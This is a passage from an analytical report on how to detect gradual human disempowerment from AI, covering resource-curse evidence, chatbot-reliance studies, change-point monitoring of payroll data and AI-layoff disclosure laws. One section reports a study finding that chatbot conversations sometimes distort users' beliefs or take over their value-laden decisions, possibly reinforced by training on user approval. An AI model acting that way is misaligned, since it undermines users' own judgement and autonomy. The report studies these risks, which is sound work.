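| Countries without oil | 1.67 | 3.70 | +2.03 |

The difference-in-differences is −0.18 − 2.03, or −2.21 points. Oil producers' own rate of democratisation hardly changed, so comparing these countries only with their own past would show almost no effect. The gap opened because other countries began to democratise more than twice as often as before. Haber and Menaldo devoted about half of their study to following resource-rich countries one by one, without a comparison group. They included other countries in their larger regressions, but assumed that oil had the same effect in 1850 as in 2000. Similarly, citizens of a state funded mainly by AI revenue could keep all their existing rights and still lose out, if they failed to gain rights that people elsewhere were gaining.

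Country fixed effects removed the lasting differences that worried Haber and Menaldo, but they also discard information. A country that has been oil-rich and authoritarian throughout adds almost nothing to the estimate, because neither condition changes. Both teams also used year effects, which would bring back the missing-intercept problem if governments everywhere came to depend on AI revenue during the same few years.

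The dispute also shows why the time horizon matters. With 1984 as the date of the change, Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $1,000 of oil income per person lowered the Polity score by 0.3 points after one year and 1.5 points after five. The effect seems to build up steadily, by about 0.3 points a year, which is easy to miss. Researchers who looked for AI's effect on institutions one year after a change in tax revenue would probably find nothing, even if the hypothesis is true.

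The oil result also has weaknesses. With a one-year lag and the break set at 1980, the estimated effect after the break is negative but not significant. It becomes significant only when the break is set at 1982 or later. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Many of the countries that democratised after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where debt crises and the end of Soviet power could have brought down governments whether or not they had oil. Controls for democratic trends in each region reduce this problem but may not remove it.

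Later research suggests that the effect depends on where a country starts. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but it did no harm where democracy was already strong. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that a political resource curse exists, but they find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they conclude that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, a recent producer, in the way the theory predicts. The oil evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about AI. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens helps rulers who already ignore them, but there is much less evidence that it makes working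 democracies undemocratic.

The Polity score is also a poor measure of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since they expect elections to continue but lose influence. A closer measure would be how strongly government decisions follow public opinion. Suppose a government adopts 50% of the proposals that 80% of citizens support, and 20% of those that only 20% support. A 60-point difference in support then goes with a 30-point difference in the adoption rate, a slope of 0.5. If the two adoption rates later become 40% and 30%, the slope has fallen to 0.17, though an index of democratic institutions might not change. Researchers could test whether the slope falls further in countries that come to rely more on AI revenue, if comparable opinion data exist from before the change.

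### Loss of judgement in chatbot conversations

The evidence on individuals is more direct. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for three things that could happen to a user: forming false beliefs, handing moral judgements to the chatbot, or letting it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

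Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and advice on when to send them, and apparently sent the messages word for word. A few later regretted sending them and said the messages weren't really theirs.

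These ratings mostly measure potential harm, because a chat log rarely shows what the user did next. The study also can't show what the same people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot what to text an ex-partner might otherwise have asked a friend, or written a worse message alone.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This result comes from a different sample, conversations on which users had left feedback, so a change in who leaves feedback could explain it. Sharma and colleagues leave the cause open. They also found that users gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may simply like being told what to do, but companies that train models on such ratings may encourage the behaviour.

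Individual reliance is still a long way from a collective loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues separate the two themselves, and note that losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, need not disempower anyone. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity's resilience is said to have rested on its many parts failing in different ways. Reliance on chatbots could therefore matter collectively if it made many people wrong in the same direction. When N people each make a judgement with error variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

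variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If 1,000 people make independent errors, the typical error of their average answer is about 3% of one person's typical error. If relying on the same chatbot raises the correlation between their errors to 0.1, the figure is about 32%. An experiment could measure this correlation by randomly assigning people to work with one chatbot, several different ones or none, and asking them all the same questions. Usage logs can't measure it because they have no comparison group.

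### Objections to the mechanism

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society in them slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, which could slow the process, reverse it or cause a sudden upheaval. Fear of AI could produce strikes or new laws before AI has displaced many people, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

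Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition between firms and between states to weaken it. That is plausible for a single firm or country, but less so for a broad political movement. Neither side estimates how strong the opposing forces are. Resistance would also complicate the job studies. If unions win limits on AI at the firms where it threatens the most jobs, employment at those firms will hold up, and comparing them with other firms will show little effect even though the threat was real.

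Falling employment may not reduce people's power, either. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that wealth and formal rights may not be enough, and they cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its early advantage. Retired people are also an imperfect example because they live in countries where others still work and pay taxes. Researchers could compare how closely policy follows the wishes of retired people and of workers with similar incomes. Finding no difference would suggest that a person's influence doesn't depend on having a job, but it wouldn't show what happens when hardly anyone has one.

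Some publications put dates on the loss of human control, and readers should check where the numbers come from. Sahoo models C, the capacity of human institutions to challenge AI recommendations, as

C next year = C × (1 − δ × D − α × unused)

where D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and *unused* equals 1 if people don't exercise their capacity that year and 0 if they do. The erosion rates are δ = 8% and α = 9% a year. Sahoo took them from research on other subjects, such as outsourcing, prison privatisation and memory, and didn't estimate them from institutions that use AI. One of the cited results is a loss of 10 to 15% a month, which would compound to between 72 and 86% a year, but Sahoo treats it as support for a yearly rate of 10 to 15%.

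With these rates, the loss of capacity becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates give 40 to 50 years, and faster ones give 8 to 12. The endpoint is the same in every case, which Sahoo finds reassuring, but the equation guarantees this because it has no term for training, hiring or reform. Capacity can only fall or stay where it is, and any steady delegation eventually reduces it to zero.

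The model's only comparison with real data doesn't test it. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, such as long-term planning and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the government spends trillions of dollars a year. In any case, the decline began long before AI systems could have been allocating the budget. Sahoo acknowledges that the model still needs a proper validation, which would fit it to more than 30 years of data from many institutions.

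## Detecting a structural shift in time to act

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose influence permanently. If they are right, an accurate estimate of AI's effects is useful only while governments and voters can still respond. The studies so far estimate past effects, so researchers could choose a period and wait years for better records. An analyst monitoring AI's effects has to decide each month, as new figures arrive, whether to raise an alarm, without knowing when a change will begin.

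### Finding a break in past data

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, such as a drop in entry-level hiring that persists after a recession ends. If researchers know the date of the break, they can compare the averages before and after it. If they don't, they run the same test for every possible date and keep the largest difference. The largest of dozens of differences will often be large by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated these thresholds in 1993. If the search skips the first and last 15% of the data, the largest difference in a single average has to exceed about three standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96.

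The search skips both ends of the data because it needs several observations on each side of a date to compute the averages before and after it. In five years of monthly data, this rules out the last nine months. Frank and colleagues' search for breaks in unemployment risk required at least 12 months between breaks, a rule that normally excludes the final year too. These tests are therefore poor at detecting a recent shift, though they are good at dating an old one.

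### Checking every month

An analyst could instead repeat an ordinary significance test every month. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

Real monthly tests are correlated, because most people employed in May have the same job in June. If all 12 tests always gave the same result, the chance of at least one false alarm would stay at 5%. If each test uses all the data so far, and each month adds the same amount of new information, the chance is about 20%. It keeps rising as long as the checks continue, so an analyst who never raises the threshold for significance will eventually report a change that didn't happen.

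*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) builds on a method that Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed in 1996. The analyst compares each new month with a stable learning period and raises an alarm when the difference crosses a threshold. If the learning period is long, the threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at about 5%. Engineers set factory control charts by the average time between false alarms, so a false alarm will eventually occur. That is tolerable when checking a machine is cheap, but less so when an alarm could lead to a new law.

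One type of control chart, the cumulative sum, shows how the threshold trades false alarms against delay. Each month the analyst adds the latest widening of a gap to a running total, subtracts an allowance for normal variation, and never lets the total fall below zero:

total this month = max(0, total last month + widening − allowance)

Suppose a gap starts to widen by 0.42 points a month and the allowance is 0.20, so the total grows by 0.22 a month. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes in the tenth month. With a threshold of 4, it comes in the nineteenth, but random variation causes fewer alarms.

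*Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) shows mathematically that smaller changes take longer to detect. Changes that occur long after monitoring begins can also take longer, because the earlier months without a change dilute the evidence. Resetting the total to zero reduces this problem, which matters for AI because its main effects may begin years after monitoring does. None of these procedures identifies the cause of a change, so an analyst would still have to rule out other causes, such as a recession or a tax reform.

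### How long the payroll gap took to show

The ADP payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides a real example. Between November 2022 and June 2026, a period of 43 months, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6. If the gap widened evenly, it grew by

17.9 / 43 = 0.42 points a month

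At that pace, the gap would have reached 7.1 points after about 17 months, in April 2024, giving a study an even chance of detecting it. After about 24 months, it would have reached the minimum detectable effect of 10.1 points, which gives an 80% chance. This timing is broadly consistent with the February 2026 version of the study, in which the declines became significant in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

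The calculation assumes the gap widened evenly and the standard error stayed constant. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions and on the estimate used.

| Assumption | Months to an even chance of detection | Months to an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Even widening, constant error | 17 | 24 |
| Error grows with the square root of time | 7 | 14 |
| Gap grows with the square of time | 27 | 32 |
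| Even widening, threshold adjusted for 43 monthly checks | 28 | 35 |
| Even widening, estimate after all controls | 60 | 86 |

The error may well have been smaller early on, when occupations had had less time to drift apart for other reasons. An effect that starts slowly and accelerates takes longer to detect. Testing each month at the adjusted threshold of 0.05/43, or about 0.12%, raises the requirement from 1.96 to 3.25 standard errors. This is stricter than necessary because the monthly checks are correlated.

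The last row uses the estimate of 8.0 points (standard error 5.7), which controls for interest rates, remote work and college share. If AI's true effect were that large, a study would need about seven years to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The assumption that the gap widens at a steady pace is also questionable. On the Stanford lab's dashboard, young women's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind that in the least exposed by an average of 5.8 points a year since November 2022, but by 1.8 points over the latest year. For young men, the figures are 5.2 and 4.2. An analyst who assumed a constant pace would have overestimated the latest year's change, though one year's figures may be unreliable because the least exposed group is small.

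Publication adds to the delay. The first payroll paper came out in August 2025, 16 months after the gap would have become significant under the simplest assumptions. The dashboard has reduced this lag to about two months. Governments then need time to act. California's law on AI layoff notices, SB 951, completed its passage on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026) and takes effect in July 2027, nine months later. Detection, publication and that wait together take 28 to 35 months, even if legislators need no time to write and debate the law.

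AI changes a lot in the 17 to 24 months needed for detection alone. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, which is slower than the recent pace that Frank and colleagues cite, it would double four to six times in that period, and models could complete tasks 19 to 64 times as long. Task length doesn't measure effects on jobs, and firms adopt new models more slowly than AI companies release them. But by the time researchers had shown how one generation of AI affected hiring, employers would be deciding what to do with a much more capable one.

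### Choosing indicators in advance

Analysts can save some time and avoid picking whichever figures look alarming if they choose their indicators in advance. The economist William Nordhaus (2017) did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* for a much larger change than the payroll gap. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year because rapidly improving information technology replaces labour and is used to produce more of itself. He first worked out what a growth model would predict, then tested six signs on American data.

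The Stanford lab updated his list in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The new list has 12 indicators, including three of his signs and additions such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result in 2017 | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, because good estimates are hard to maintain |
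| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but singularity only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive, but more than a century away | Two indicators mild, one strong |
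| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus got the date of 2100 by assuming that capital's share would keep rising at its rate since 2000, about 0.47 percentage points a year, until it reached 80%. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the share is about that high. He calls such projections primitive. A straight line could put the date too late, because growth in the model accelerates.

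Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output. The Stanford researchers think it might rise at first but would eventually fall, as each machine produced more. An indicator like this can't serve as a warning until its users agree which direction signals a structural shift.

The Stanford researchers also set fixed rules for grading each indicator. They fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate the range of values that would be normal afterwards. A value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, down from seven in May. The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation.

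If nothing had changed, we would expect about a fifth of the 12 indicators, or two to three, to reach at least the mild category by chance. Six did, but the simulations assume that each trend stopped in 2010. The researchers chose this assumption so that a continuing trend would count as evidence. Capital's share of income is therefore graded as strong evidence even though it is only continuing its earlier rise. This means we can learn little from the grades about whether anything changed after ChatGPT's release.

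Nordhaus's simulation also shows the risk of relying on pay data. In it, capital's share of income approaches 100%, yet wage growth keeps accelerating and reaches 200% a year in year 80. Someone tracking only pay would see workers getting much richer and miss what Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment.

### How much evidence justifies acting

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* recommends that governments base labour policy on observed job losses, wages and productivity rather than on forecasts. It acknowledges that this assumes disruption will take years, leaving time to react. Waiting for good evidence does little harm if the damage can be repaired, but if it can't, a government that waits for proof may lose its only chance to prevent it.

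Let C be the cost of acting when no shift is under way, and L the loss that action would have prevented when one is. If p is the probability of a shift, acting pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a shift and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, the government should act once a shift is more likely than not. If missing a shift is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should act once the probability of a shift exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

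This 5% has nothing to do with the 5% of a significance test. The rule needs the probability of a shift given the data, which a p-value doesn't provide. That probability depends partly on how likely a shift seemed beforehand. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a permanent shift has begun. A monitor that detects 80% of real shifts and has a 5% false-alarm rate then raises an alarm. The probability becomes

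0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.25

which is well above the threshold. If the alarm comes from 12 independent, unadjusted monthly tests, with their 46% false-alarm rate, the probability rises only to about 4%, even if those tests never miss a real shift. So a government that is willing to act on a low probability still needs a monitor with few false alarms.

Critics can fairly object that the rule allows action on weak evidence. Anyone can lower the threshold by claiming a bigger loss, and a loss 1,000 times as large as the harm from a false alarm lowers it to 0.1%. Nobody has observed permanent disempowerment, so any estimate of its harm is a guess. Opponents of restrictions can use the same formula, for example by arguing that slower AI progress would delay medical treatments and cause deaths, which are irreversible. Repeated false alarms would also make the public less willing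 to believe later warnings.

The rule is easier to defend for measures that are cheap and easy to undo. Each measure needs its own threshold, because cheaper ones usually prevent less harm. If wage insurance costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 5, the threshold is 17%. If a ban on automating certain jobs costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 20, the threshold is 33%.

Governments can also avoid months of debate by agreeing on a response before they need it. A bill by the American senator Ron Wyden would automatically extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). But the unemployment rate may hardly move if firms hire fewer beginners without laying anyone off.

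### Whether data can reveal a point of no return

A change is irreversible if people could not undo it even if they tried. Employment records can't establish this before anyone makes the attempt, even when the trend is steep. Researchers can observe small reversals, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and measure how long recovery takes. They could also follow firms that drop an AI tool and record how quickly those firms refill the jobs it had replaced.

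Suppose it takes ten years to train a senior auditor, and audit firms stop recruiting beginners. After one year they can catch up by recruiting twice as many. After 15 years, there are few experienced auditors left to train anyone, although employment of senior auditors may have looked healthy for most of that time. A warning is early enough if

detection delay + publication lag + time to respond < time until recovery becomes impossible

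Researchers can estimate the left side, which is 28 to 35 months in the payroll example. The right side is much harder to estimate, because successful small reversals don't prove that a large one would work. A single firm that gives up its AI system can hire experienced people from competitors, but if every firm did this at once, there might be nobody to hire. Data on recovery times could therefore show that a change is getting harder to reverse, but not the last point at which it could be reversed.

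### What governments and researchers now track

The Stanford lab runs three sets of AI Economic Indicators: the tracker based on Nordhaus's tests, a collection of surveys of AI use, and the Canaries Dashboard, which it runs with ADP. The dashboard updates the payroll comparison every month. At launch, it covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. It is the fastest source with both age and occupation, a combination that the main official surveys either lack or measure too imprecisely for small groups. However, it has the same limits as the payroll study.

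*The Iceberg Index* (2025) argues that official statistics will show AI's effects too late, because much of the early change happens on freelance platforms and in AI tools that conventional reporting doesn't cover. Governments could then spend billions training people in skills that AI has already displaced.

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that several American states have turned to employers for information. Since 2025, New York has asked firms that file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. In the first year, no notice cited AI. Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers across the United States cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts, 21% of the total, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The two sources cover different areas and kinds of layoff, but it is hard to believe that AI caused none of New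 York's mass layoffs. Firms may be more willing to mention AI to investors than on a government form.

Connecticut's rule on layoff notices took effect in October 2026. California's law will require employers to disclose when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations, and will require the state to publish a quarterly summary. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would also have made firms report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Hiring matters more than layoffs here because the payroll gap comes from fewer hires. California also has an AI-Unemployment Tracker based on benefit claims, which would miss most graduates who have never had a job.

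New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing the AI Labor Information Act. The act would require firms with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded firms, to report each year how many workers they displaced or hired because of AI and how many positions they left unfilled, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). In July it still needed the governor's signature.

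The question about unfilled positions covers the right outcome, but to answer it an employer must guess how many people it would have hired without AI. The reports would also come late, since a firm that stopped hiring in January would not have to disclose this until March of the following year, 14 months later.

One bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs. Another, the Workforce Transparency Act, would have federal agencies collect data on AI and work from companies that volunteer it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Those companies may differ from other firms, and the bill requires them to aggregate the data to protect privacy, so researchers could not link AI use to individual jobs.

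### The missing data

Researchers lack a record of AI use linked to employers' payroll records, with each worker's age and occupation. For every firm and month, it would show who joined, who left, workers' hours and pay, and when and how heavily the firm used AI in each kind of work. Researchers could then check whether young workers are missing from firms that use AI or from exposed occupations everywhere. They could also follow people who were not hired at one firm to their next job.

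Parts of this record already exist. ADP has workers' ages and occupations, Ramp has firms' payments for AI, and the Danish study links AI use to employment records in 11 occupations. American employers already report each worker's wages to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. Adding occupation to those reports, and asking a random sample of firms about AI use, would cover many more employers than any company's client list. Asking firms about their AI use is also better than asking about its effects, because a manager can know what the firm uses.

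Even with such data, these methods would detect some parts of disempowerment much earlier than others.

| Change | Could monitoring detect it early? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hire fewer beginners in exposed jobs | Yes, probably within two to three years | Remote work and other rival causes |
| Employment falls at firms that use AI heavily | Yes, with linked records | No such records in the United States |
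| Firms let AI make decisions and purchases | Possibly | Nobody collects comparable figures |
| Labour's share of national income falls | Slowly | The decline began before generative AI |
| Governments rely less on taxing workers | Yes, but not the cause | Tax laws change at the same time |
| Governments respond less to citizens | Probably not | The effect may take decades, and there are few countries to compare |
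| Nearly everyone loses bargaining power at once | Not with comparisons between groups | No comparison group |

Monitoring works best for AI's first effects on jobs, because there are millions of workers, frequent records and still some occupations that AI has barely touched. An alarm would be a reason to watch taxes and politics more closely, but it would not show that people were losing influence, since past technologies have also eliminated entry-level jobs. A lack of alarms would be only limited reassurance, because people could lose influence over the state without losing their jobs first.
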